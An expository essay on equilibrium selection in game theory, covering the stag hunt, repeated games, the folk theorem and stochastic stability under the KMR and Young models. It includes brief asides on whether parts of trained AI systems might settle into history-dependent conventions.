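# How learning and rare mistakes select one equilibrium among many, and whether AI training does the same

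## Games with several equilibria, and why the choice between them matters

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice for each person depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have more than one, and the definition doesn't determine which one people will play. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. In the early 1990s, several theorists approached it by studying where a population ends up if its members adapt to one another and occasionally make mistakes. Under some conditions, the population spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium in the long run. The same problem arises for computer programs that learn by trial and error, and for a single trained system if it contains parts that adapt to one another.

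### The stag hunt

The usual example goes back to Rousseau, who imagined hunters waiting for a deer while a hare runs past one of them. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) gives a version with two hunters. A hare is worth 3, and either hunter can catch one alone. A share in a stag is worth 4, but catching a stag takes both hunters, and a hunter who tries alone gets 0.

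| Payoff to you | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 1. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3. Both combinations are therefore strict Nash equilibria, meaning that any player who changes alone ends up worse off. This is a coordination game, a game with two or more strict equilibria in which each player wants to match what the others do.

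There is a third equilibrium, in which the hunters randomise. Suppose the other hunter goes for stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so the two are equally good when p = 3/4. If each hunts stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. It is not strict, because neither would lose by changing, and a slight shift in expectations upsets it. This mixed equilibrium is mainly useful as a dividing line. In a large population whose members drift towards whichever choice currently earns more, stag hunting spreads if more than 75 per cent already hunt stag, and hare hunting spreads if fewer do. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning without mistakes leads to it. Skyrms points out that the basin for hare in this game is three times the size of the basin for stag.

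Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Hare is the risk-dominant one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, compared two equilibria by multiplying what each player would lose by deviating alone. A player loses 1 by deviating from stag and 3 by deviating from hare, so the products are 1 and 9, and the larger product makes hare risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, comparing one player's losses gives the same order. A simpler test with the same result is to compare average payoffs against an opponent who is equally likely to play stag or hare, where stag earns 2 and hare earns 3.

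One argument that sensible players should go for the 4 comes from Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. The hunters know they would agree to hunt stag if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, think this comes close to assuming collective rationality. As a counterexample, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. They suspect many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk it over. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they were somewhat uneasy about the justification, and Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. More demanding definitions of equilibrium don't help much with the choice either, because every strict equilibrium satisfies all the established ones.

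With more than two hunters, theorists disagree about what makes an equilibrium safer. Suppose it takes all three hunters to catch the stag, and a hare is worth 45 per cent of a share in it. Hare is the safer equilibrium under Harsanyi and Selten's full definition. By van Damme and Carlsson's formulas, the threshold above which hare is risk dominant under that definition is about 38 per cent of a stag share with three hunters, down from one half with two. Under a rival criterion from the economist Werner Güth, the threshold stays at one half for any number of hunters, so stag is safer.

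Only a quarter of the best available payoff is at stake in the hunt, but Skyrms argues that much larger matters have the same structure. Everyone in a population may prefer a different arrangement to the present one, yet nobody gains by changing first. Both arrangements are then equilibria, but only the better one carries a risk. A convention is an equilibrium that a population plays because its members expect one another to play it. Hume's example was two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to.

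### How repetition multiplies equilibria

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium if the players meet once. In one version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

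Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. This fraction, called the discount factor, can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. A strategy is now a rule for responding to everything that has happened so far, and very different rules can each form an equilibrium when both players follow the same one.

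*Always-defect* is one equilibrium at any discount factor, because a player who cooperates against an opponent who always defects loses 1 today and gains nothing later.

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. A player who defects first gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Defecting leaves that player worse off overall if δ is above 1/3.

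*Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last action after a good payoff (3 or 4) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one cheats. The cheater gets 4 and defects again in the next round, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Compared with continued cooperation, the cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, which leaves it worse off if δ is above 1/2.

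If δ is 2/3, for example, all three are equilibria of the same game. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. (Grim trigger fits this format as "cooperate only if both cooperated last time".) When two reinforcement learners take turns finding the best reply to each other, only these three strategies can survive over any range of discount factors. Win-stay lose-shift also requires twice the reward for mutual cooperation to exceed the sum of the lone defector's payoff and the payoff for mutual defection, here 6 against 5. The better-known tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, does not survive because after a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and either would do better to forgive.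 Usui and Ueda's learners compute an exact best reply while the opponent's strategy stays fixed, so the result shows where learning can settle but not which of these equilibria it reaches.

Longer memories allow far more equilibria. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone claimed it. Each player has a payoff they can secure even when everyone else tries to hold them down, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. Any pattern of play that gives each player more than this on average can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the short proof. Everyone follows the pattern until some player departs from it, and the others then hold that player down forever, so a patient player would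 lose more by departing than they would gain.

The pattern can be unfair. Two players might repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and the first player exploits the second in the third. Their average payoffs are then about 3.3 and 2 per round. Since both exceed 1, patient players can keep this up indefinitely.

One weakness of the proof is that carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to do it. James Friedman had already solved this problem for patterns of play that give everyone more than an equilibrium of the single-round game does. If anyone departs from the pattern, all players switch to that equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to deviate. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in two-player games credible threats can support every outcome the folk theorem allows. With three or more players, they needed a further condition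 so that the group could reward the punishers. Impatience or a known last round does shrink the set of equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the only equilibrium for players with a discount factor below 1/2 is to defect in every round, while at exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear. When the last round is fixed and known, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

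Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are history-dependent equilibria, in which players' current moves depend on past play. Such equilibria recreate the stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 60 per cent chance of another round, and allows only grim trigger and always-defect. Two grim players expect 5 each and two defectors 2.5 each. A defector who meets a grim player expects 4.5, and the grim player 1.5. A player who deviates from mutual grim trigger loses 0.5, and one who deviates from mutual defection loses 1, so cooperation is payoff dominant and defection is risk dominant, as with stag and hare. More patience can make cooperation risk dominant too. In the game used above, with δ at 2/3, the losses are 3 and 1.

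### Mistakes and the long run

Two grim players and two win-stay lose-shift players look alike if no one makes a mistake, because both pairs cooperate in every round. Mistakes make the pairs behave differently, and we can work out how with a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state. Usui and Ueda model play between strategies with one round of memory as a chain with four states, one for each combination of moves in the last round. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. Without mistakes, a pair of grim players has two states it can never leave, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and where it spends its time depends on where it began. With even a tiny chance of a mistake, every state can be reached from every other, so there is exactly one stationary distribution and the starting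 point has no effect in the long run.

Suppose each player does the opposite of what their strategy prescribes in 1 per cent of rounds. A slip by either player ends mutual cooperation in the grim pair, which happens with a chance of about 2 in 100 per round. Cooperation resumes only if both slip in the same round, a chance of 1 in 10,000, so in the long run the pair cooperates in only 0.5 per cent of rounds. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to mutual cooperation within two rounds of a single slip, so they cooperate about 96 per cent of the time. As mistakes become rarer, the grim pair's share of cooperative rounds falls towards zero, while the other pair's rises towards one.

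In this calculation the strategies stay fixed and only the moves vary. The selection theorems apply the same reasoning to whole conventions, based on how many mistakes it takes to leave each one. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) also works at that level. Each state of its chain is an entire stable population, and the chain changes state when newcomers successfully invade.

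### Composite agents and three questions

A composite agent is a system that acts as one but is made of parts with their own aims or learning rules. Firms and committees are examples, and some researchers think neural networks may be too. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each part of a network as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. They model the whole as a weighted combination of these distributions and ask when every part does better inside the combination than on its own terms. All the parts can gain if they combine by multiplying their probabilities (each raised to the power of its weight) and there are at least three possible outcomes. The parts cannot all gain if there are only two outcomes or if the whole averages the probabilities.

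In that model the weights are fixed in advance and the analysis concerns a single moment, so the same parts with the same weights always produce the same whole. The same parts could produce different wholes if they were held together by understandings that depend on history. Two departments of a firm might help each other because each expects help in return, or withhold help because each expects none. An outsider would see two different firms, even if the people and incentives were identical. *Building routines* (2010), an economic model of two partners who learn to cooperate, shows how early events can have lasting effects. At first one partner cannot monitor the other well, and cooperation requires wasteful punishment. Shared experience makes monitoring easier, but revealing information reduces their payoffs, so it can be best for the partners to stop before they have revealed everything.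 The routines they end up with can then depend on their history. If the parts of a trained AI system relied on such understandings, knowing the parts would not be enough to predict what the system does.

We can ask three separate questions about any such system: whether a single run of learning settles down, whether different runs settle on the same behaviour, and whether the settled behaviour looks like the pursuit of one fixed goal.

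The starting point can determine which equilibrium a population reaches, but rare mistakes remove its influence in the long run. Without mistakes, a large population playing the stag hunt settles on a convention from almost any start, but runs that begin with 80 per cent and 70 per cent stag hunters settle on different ones. With rare mistakes, no run stays at one convention forever, and the share of time spent at each is the same for all runs that last long enough. *Selection processes for subagents*, an exploratory post on how training might produce parts with their own aims, notes that a competitive market can also settle at radically different efficient outcomes depending on who owned what at the start.

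*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example that bears on the question about a fixed goal. John and David share one pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Both like cheese least. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy; David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They start with cheese. If someone offers anchovy and then pepperoni, they take the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni. If the offers come in the opposite order, they take the pepperoni and John vetoes the anchovy. Each run settles, but the final topping depends on the order of the offers. No single scale of values fits this behaviour. The pair won't trade anchovy for pepperoni or mushroom, or either of them for anchovy, so a single scale would have to rank all three equally. Yet the pair will trade mushroom for pepperoni.

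Wentworth once argued that committees of this kind were a natural alternative to an agent with one goal. *Why Not Subagents?* retracts that argument. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both can gain from signing a contract in advance under which each gives up a veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once no such gains remain, the pair behaves like an agent with a single goal. This newer argument assumes that contracts are binding, that the members expect roughly the same offers, and that they can agree on terms. Bargaining determines those terms, so two committees with identical members could end up with different fixed goals.

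## The theorems: how rare mistakes pick out one convention

Around 1990, theorists usually used two tests for whether a population would stay at an equilibrium. An evolutionarily stable strategy resists invasion by a few newcomers who act differently. An attractor is a state to which a population returns from any nearby starting point. In the stag hunt, both conventions pass both tests, because a few hunters who deviate from either one earn less than the rest and switch back.

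Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected that these tests don't capture long-run stability when random disturbances keep coming. According to Imhof (2005), theirs seems to be the first continuous-time model in which successful strategies spread while shocks continually hit the population. A single small shock dies out, but over a long enough time, several shocks in the same direction will arrive close together and carry the population into another basin of attraction. The remaining problem is to work out how much time the population spends at each convention.

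Foster and Young's answer was the stochastically stable state. In the form now usual for Markov chains, let ε be the probability of a mistake and μ(x) the long-run share of time spent in state x. Then x is stochastically stable if μ(x) tends to a number above zero as ε tends to zero. The definition uses a limit because every state has some share of the time at any fixed ε above zero. Setting ε to zero doesn't work either, since a population that never makes mistakes stays wherever it first settles. As ε shrinks, moves between conventions still happen, but some become far rarer than others.

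The older tests and the newer one can give different results. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) models AI agents that share their output with humans and trade only with agents that follow the same rule. This norm resists rare invaders but is not stochastically stable, because its followers do very badly once they are in the minority.

### Ten students and two computer systems

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) gave the idea its best-known form, which economists call the KMR model. Its leading example is a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two computer systems. The students meet in random pairs and can work together only if their systems match. A match on the better system is worth 2 to each student, a match on the worse one is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0.

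The model has three assumptions:

- **Inertia.** Students don't all reconsider their choice at every moment, so today's pattern of use is a fair guide to tomorrow's.
- **Myopia.** A student who does reconsider moves to whichever system is earning its users more at present, without trying to foresee what the others will do next. In a large population this is the best reply to current play.
- **Mistakes.** In each period, each student independently ends up with the other system with probability ε. The student may have slipped or experimented, or may have moved out and made room for a newcomer who doesn't know the local habit.

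Suppose z students use the better system. Each of them has z − 1 fellow users among nine possible partners and earns 2(z − 1)/9 on average. Each user of the worse system has 9 − z fellow users and earns (9 − z)/9. The better system earns more if z is above 3.67, so it needs at least four users. It therefore takes four mistakes to move a dormitory from everyone using the worse system to everyone using the better one, and seven to move it back, because the number using the better system has to fall from ten to three.

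If every student reconsiders in every period, the mistakes needed to leave a convention must all happen in the same period. There are 210 ways to choose four students out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven, so for small ε the chance per period of leaving the worse convention is about 210ε⁴, and the chance of leaving the better one is about 120ε⁷. In the long run, moves in the two directions must be equally frequent, because the population can't leave a convention again until it has come back. The ratio of time spent at the worse convention to time spent at the better one is therefore about 120ε⁷/210ε⁴, or (4/7)ε³. With a mistake rate of 10 per cent, the population spends about 7 periods in 10,000 at the worse convention. At 1 per cent, it spends about 6 in 10 million there. More inertia would let mistakes build up over several periods, which changes the constant 4/7 but not the power of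 ε.

### Counting mistakes with trees

With two conventions, it is enough to compare the number of mistakes needed to move from each to the other. With three or more, a population may pass from one convention to another by way of a third, and the exit that takes the fewest mistakes may not lead to the convention we are interested in. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, mathematicians who studied physical systems under small random disturbances, had already developed a method that accounts for these indirect routes. Both the KMR model and Young's work rely on it, and it also appears in the theory of gradient descent.

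Without mistakes, the process has sets of states that it can't leave once it enters them. In a coordination game, these are usually the conventions. The resistance from one convention to another is the least number of mistakes on any path from the first to the second. If the resistance is r, the probability of the transition is of order ε to the power r.

We can draw each convention as a point. A tree pointing to convention x has exactly one arrow leaving every other convention, and following the arrows from any point leads to x. With three conventions X, Y and Z, there are three trees pointing to X. In the first, Y and Z each have an arrow straight to X. In the second, Y leads to Z and Z leads to X. In the third, Z leads to Y and Y leads to X. Y and Z also have three trees each. With four conventions, each would have 16 trees.

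The trees matter because of an exact formula for the stationary distribution, which holds for any Markov chain with finitely many states in which every state can be reached from every other. For each tree pointing to x, multiply the transition probabilities along its arrows. Add up these products over all the trees pointing to x and call the sum w(x). Then

μ(x) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all states y).

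When mistakes are rare, a tree whose arrows cost r₁, r₂ and so on contributes an amount of order ε to the power r₁ + r₂ + …. The cheapest tree dominates the sum, since the other trees carry higher powers of ε. If γ(x) is the cost of the cheapest tree pointing to x, and γ* is the smallest such cost for any state, then

μ(x) is of order ε^(γ(x) − γ*).

As ε vanishes, the process spends a positive share of its time in state x only if γ(x) equals γ*. The stochastically stable states are therefore the ones with the minimum-resistance trees. Young called γ(x) the stochastic potential of x and proved that the trees need only include the conventions, not the states in between. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) restates this lemma and applies it to a quite different learning rule.

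Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, illustrates the method with norms about property in marriage. Each partner proposes that the husband own everything, that the wife own everything, or that they own it jointly. If they disagree, both get nothing. A sole owner gets 5 and the other partner 1, while joint owners get 3 each.

Suppose the norm is that husbands own everything, and a fraction p of men start proposing that the wife should. A woman who follows the norm gets 1 with probability 1 − p. If she asks to be the owner, she gets 5 with probability p. The two are equally good at p = 1/6, so it takes mistakes by a sixth of the men to move the women, and once enough women have moved, men do best to follow them. The same reasoning gives the other costs, as shares of one sex that must depart from the norm:

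| From | To husband owns | To joint ownership | To wife owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband owns | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Joint ownership | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| Wife owns | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

The tree in which both one-sided norms lead straight to joint ownership has a total resistance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The tree that goes from the husband's ownership to the wife's and then to joint ownership has a lower total, 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, as does its mirror image. The lowest total for a tree pointing to either one-sided norm is 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24, which is higher, so joint ownership prevails nearly all of the time in the long run. Young explains that a norm with a very dissatisfied group is easy to dislodge because a few deviations are enough to make that group want to try something else.

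### The stag hunt with ten hunters

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, a population of ten has eleven possible states, from no stag hunters to ten. If z hunters go for stag, each of them earns 4(z − 1)/9 on average and each hare hunter earns 3. Stag earns more if z is above 7.75.

Without any mistakes, learning leads from any state with one to seven stag hunters to all-hare, and from eight or nine to all-stag. In the tree pointing to all-hare that needs the fewest mistakes, the only arrow that requires any is therefore the one out of all-stag, which has to reach the state with seven stag hunters and so takes 3. In the corresponding tree pointing to all-stag, the only arrow that requires mistakes leads from all-hare to the state with eight stag hunters, which takes 8. The difference is 5 mistakes, so the time at stag divided by the time at hare is of order ε⁵. If every hunter reconsiders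 each round and errs 10 per cent of the time, the population is at the stag convention for about 5 rounds in a million.

So rare mistakes select the worse equilibrium here and the better one in the dormitory. The two games differ in what players get from a mismatch. Both computer systems are worthless to a student whose partner uses the other one, so only the value of a match counts. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, while a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare gets nothing. Mailath and colleagues proved that rare mistakes select the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever the worst outcome is equally bad for both actions.

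Their main theorem covers every symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria in which both players do the same thing. Let a be the payoff when both choose the first action and d the payoff when both choose the second. When the players differ, the one who chose the first action gets b and the other gets c. In a population of N, the first action earns more if the number of its users exceeds

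z* = [N(d − b) + a − d] / (a − b − c + d).

For the ten hunters, z* is (30 + 1)/4, or 7.75. If N is even, then as the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the long-run share of time spent in the first convention approaches 100% when z* is below N/2, and the share spent in the second does so when z* is above N/2. The first action is risk dominant if a + b is greater than c + d, which in a large population is equivalent to z* being below N/2. This gives the theorem that, in large enough populations, rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on how fast players adjust, as long as the action that currently earns more gains users.

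The condition on population size is needed because nobody can be their own partner. A stag hunter has one fewer stag hunter among possible partners than a hare hunter does, and in a small group this can change which convention wins. If the first action is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, it is sure to win in an even-sized population only if N is greater than 2(a − d)/(a + b − c − d). Suppose a hare were worth 1.9 instead of 3. Stag would then be narrowly risk dominant, and the formula would give 21. With 20 hunters, it takes 10 mistakes to leave all-stag and 11 to leave all-hare, so hare still wins. With 22 hunters, it takes 12 mistakes to leave all-stag and 11 to leave all-hare, so stag wins.

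With exactly 21 hunters, it takes 11 mistakes to leave either convention. Mistakes keep moving the population between the two, and over the long run it spends half its time in each. The same happens in any game where the two conventions are equally good and equally safe, such as driving on the left or on the right.

Players' attitudes to risk can also shift the threshold. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) adds a risk-attitude parameter to the payoffs and again identifies the selected convention by comparing how hard it is to escape from each of the two. If two groups have different attitudes, there may be a third equilibrium to compare. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), the population can, under some conditions, settle into a polarised state in which each group keeps to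 its own action.

All these theorems hold the population fixed and let the mistake rate go to zero. Letting the population grow first can change the result. William Sandholm's survey shows that over any fixed stretch of time, a large enough population almost certainly stays close to the path it would follow without noise. During that time, as Sandholm stresses, the starting point decides which convention we see, and how long selection takes is a separate question. Miękisz (2012), in *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players*, holds the mistake rate at a low level and lets the population grow. The players sit on a square grid and respond to their nearest neighbours. In some games with three actions, a large population almost never plays the stochastically stable action, even though that action is efficient and safe. It prevails in a large population only if the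 mistake rate is extremely small.

### Young's adaptive play

Young's own model appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica* as KMR. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players have no common knowledge of the game and learn only from incomplete records of what others have done. Each role in the game has a large class of people, and one person from each class plays each period. The state of the process is the record of the last m plays. Each player looks at k of these plays, drawn at random without replacement, and takes the frequencies in the sample as a forecast of what the other players will do. The player then chooses a best reply to the forecast or, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random.

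A convention in this model is a state in which the players have chosen the same strict equilibrium m times in a row. Every sample is then the same, and no one who chooses a best reply departs from the equilibrium. Shalizi, reviewing Young's book on the subject, describes a convention as everyone having made the same move "for as long as anyone can remember".

KMR's players react to what everybody is doing now, and the state is a count of how many players take each action. Adaptive play has a memory, so a mistake can keep influencing others until it drops out of the record. It is also random even without mistakes, because two players in the same period may see different samples. Each role has its own class of players, so the model can handle games in which the roles differ, such as those between landlords and tenants.

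Without mistakes, adaptive play reaches a convention with probability one in weakly acyclic games, a large class that includes coordination games, provided the samples are small enough relative to the memory. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of actions, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. In some games outside this class, players can cycle through best replies forever.

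*Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) uses an example of Young's to show why players must not see the whole record of past play. Two people can each yield or go first. If one yields and the other goes first, the one who yields gets 1 and the other gets √2; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose that in every round on record, they have both yielded or both gone first. If each reads the whole record, both see the same frequencies and make the same choice again, so they fail to coordinate forever. (The irrational payoff rules out ties, which might have let them choose differently.) If each sees only part of the record, sooner or later one will happen to see enough yielding to go first while the other sees enough going first to yield, and a run of such rounds establishes a convention.

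Which convention emerges without mistakes depends on the early plays and on the luck of the samples. With rare mistakes, the tree method applies again. Take the stag hunt with samples of ten and a memory of at least twenty. A hunter who expects stag less than 75 per cent of the time prefers hare, so three hares in a sample of ten are enough. The move from stag to hare can then go as follows:

1. Hunters in the first role go for hare by mistake three times in a row.
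2. In the rounds after that, hunters in the second role happen to draw samples that include all three mistakes, and they reply with hare.
3. Hunters in the first role now find these replies in their own samples and choose hare as well.
4. Both sides continue until the last stag hunt has dropped out of the record.

Only the first step involves mistakes. The move from hare to stag takes eight mistakes, because a hunter needs to see at least eight stags in a sample of ten. These numbers happen to match those in the KMR model with ten hunters. Hare is again the stochastically stable convention. In general, if the samples are large enough and cover at most half of the record, only a risk-dominant convention can be stochastically stable in a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria.

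These conditions may be stronger than necessary. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) reports exact calculations for memories and samples of up to four plays. In one coordination game, the risk-dominant convention was the only stochastically stable state whenever players sampled at least two plays. In another, two conventions had equal shares of long-run play in almost every case.

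A small change in how players sample has a much larger effect. The economist Sjaak Hurkens studied players who sample with replacement, so the same past play can come up several times. A single mistake can then fill a whole sample. In the stag hunt, one mistake is enough to start a move in either direction, and, as Bokrantz points out, both conventions are played a positive share of the time in the long run. Risk dominance no longer picks out one convention, even though mistakes are as likely as before.

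### More than two actions or two players

Young's abstract already notes that stochastic stability and risk dominance part ways in larger games. With three actions, one of them may be risk dominant in a pairwise comparison with each of the others and still lose. The following game works this way:

| Payoff to you | The other plays A | The other plays B | The other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
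| You play B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| You play C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each of the three actions is a convention if both players choose it. C is payoff dominant, and it also risk dominates each of the other two in a pairwise comparison. Against an opponent who is equally likely to play B or C, for example, C earns 6.5 and B earns 6.

Under adaptive play with large samples, we can measure the difficulty of a transition as the share of a sample that must consist of mistakes. Moving from B to C takes 2/5, the share of C at which B stops being the better reply. Moving back takes 3/5 if the mistakes are all plays of B, but only 3/8 if they are plays of A, because C earns nothing against A while B still earns 5. The players then switch from C to B without anyone imitating the mistakes. Moving from A to B takes only 1/8. The smallest total for a tree pointing to B is therefore 1/8 + 3/8, or 0.5, and the smallest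 for a tree pointing to C is 1/8 + 2/5, or 0.525. Rare mistakes therefore select B, though it is neither the best convention nor the safer of the two in a direct comparison with C.

A stricter condition does guarantee selection. An action is globally risk dominant if it is a best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time, whatever the opponent does otherwise. As Miękisz notes, such an action is stochastically stable in adaptive play. C is not globally risk dominant, because against an opponent who plays C and A half the time each, C earns 4 and B earns 5. Many games have no globally risk-dominant action, and finding which equilibrium is selected in those games requires working out the trees.

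With more than two players, an inefficient convention can be stochastically stable even when each player has only two actions. In 1998, Young reported four-player games in which both conventions are stochastically stable, although one is far better for everyone. His earlier paper on social coordination had stated that in a pure coordination game with any number of groups, the selected norm is always efficient, meaning that no other norm gives every group more. Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, explained how such counterexamples arise.

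Four partners must all adopt the same standard to get anything. If all four adopt A, each gets 3, and if all four adopt B, each gets 5. They start at A, and each samples s past rounds. Suppose the partner in one role chooses B by mistake s times in a row. Another partner who samples exactly those rounds expects no agreement under either standard, so B is as good a reply as A. The three others may therefore all switch to B, which gives the first partner a good reason to follow. The move from A to B takes s mistakes, and the move from B to A takes s for the same reason.

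B's higher payoff doesn't reduce the number of mistakes needed to leave A. A partner would actively prefer B if the three others had all played it together in 3/8 of the sampled rounds, but that takes three mistakes per round, or 9s/8 in total, which is more than s. Under Maruta and Okada's conditions, both conventions are stochastically stable with four players as long as neither pays more than twice as much as the other.

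Suppose that A pays its users a cent when only two or three of the four adopt it. If the partners are at B and one keeps playing A, the others earn nothing by staying at B but a cent by joining A, so they join. If the partners are at A and one keeps playing B, the other three stay because they still earn a cent from A. Leaving A now takes more mistakes than leaving B, so A is the only stochastically stable convention, even though full agreement pays 3 at A and 5 at B. If B pays the cent instead, B is the only stochastically stable convention. Any advantage when the group is split can outweigh a much larger disadvantage at full agreement, as long as that disadvantage isn't overwhelming.

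This also undermines the rule of thumb that mistakes select the convention with the largest basin of attraction. Suppose the cent makes A the better choice even for a player who sees only one other adopter, so that A has the larger basin in a natural sense. If we then raise the payoff for full agreement on B far enough and change nothing else, mistakes select B, unless the samples are extremely small.

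The KMR model gives a different answer for the same four-player game. It draws groups of four at random from one large population. If x is the share of the population using B, the expected payoff is 3(1 − x)³ from A and 5x³ from B, and these are equal when x is about 46 per cent. Leaving A therefore takes mistakes by about 46 per cent of the population and leaving B takes about 54 per cent, so only B is stochastically stable, whereas both conventions are in Young's model. According to Maruta and Okada, the results differ because Young's adaptive play keeps a separate record for each role, so one role can go on making the same mistake while the other three follow the convention. The KMR model tracks only the share using B, and mistakes are equally likely in every role.

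## Does the result depend on the kind of mistake?

All the calculations so far give every player the same chance ε of a mistake, whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, found this hard to reconcile with the usual explanations for mistakes. People should make fewer mistakes when they already earn the most the game can offer, if mistakes are experiments, and more in complicated situations if they are errors of calculation. Counting the mistakes needed to end a convention is a good guide to how likely it is to end only if all mistakes are about equally rare.

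In the example of the ten stag hunters, it takes 3 mistakes to leave all-stag and 8 to leave all-hare. Suppose hunters in hare's basin of attraction err with probability ε, but hunters in stag's basin (eight or more stag hunters) are content and err with probability ε³. The chance of leaving all-stag is then of order (ε³)³, or ε⁹, and the chance of leaving all-hare is of order ε⁸. Since ε⁹ is much smaller than ε⁸ when ε is small, stag becomes the stochastically stable convention. With ε at 1 per cent, the population spends about 37 times as long at stag as at hare. Any exponent above 8/3 would also make stag stochastically stable, as would any exponent above 3 in a large population.

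The reversal depends on the two mistake rates going to zero at different speeds. Suppose instead that hunters in stag's basin always make mistakes a hundredth as often as the others. At ε = 10 per cent, both assumptions give mistake rates of 0.001 in stag's basin and 0.1 elsewhere, and the population spends about three times as long at stag as at hare. At 1 per cent the assumptions give different rates, and with the hundredfold difference the population spends 27,000 times as long at hare as at stag. Bergin and Lipman note that a constant multiple never changes which conventions survive in the limit, but the 10 per cent case shows that it can change which one we would mostly see when the mistake rate isn't tiny.

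### Any long-run distribution is possible

Bergin and Lipman's theorem extends beyond two conventions to any finite Markov chain and nearly any way of adding mistakes to it. Mistakes must make every state reachable from every other, the process must change continuously as the mistake rates go to zero, and the chances of leaving a state may depend only on the mistake rate in that state. Without mistakes, a population stays at whichever convention it reaches, so any set of odds over the conventions is a possible long-run distribution. By the theorem, we can approximate each of these distributions as closely as we like with a process whose mistake rates are as small as we like.

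With two conventions, we can produce any long-run split of the population's time by dividing a small fixed total between the mistake rate at stag and the mistake rate at hare. If either rate is zero, the population never leaves that convention. Between these extremes, the long-run shares of time change continuously, so some division of the total gives the split we want. For example, if hunters err 1 per cent of the time at hare, an error rate of about 3 in a million at stag makes the population divide its time equally.

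With three conventions, the possible divisions of the total form a triangle, and so do the possible long-run shares of time. At a point on the edge of the first triangle, at least one convention has no mistakes. The population gets stuck at such conventions and spends no time at those that still have mistakes, so edge points go to edge points and none stays in place. Bergin and Lipman show that a map with these properties covers the whole triangle. If it missed some point, we could push every image directly away from that point until it reached the edge. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the combined map would leave at least one point in place. That point would have to lie on the edge, which is impossible because every edge point moves.

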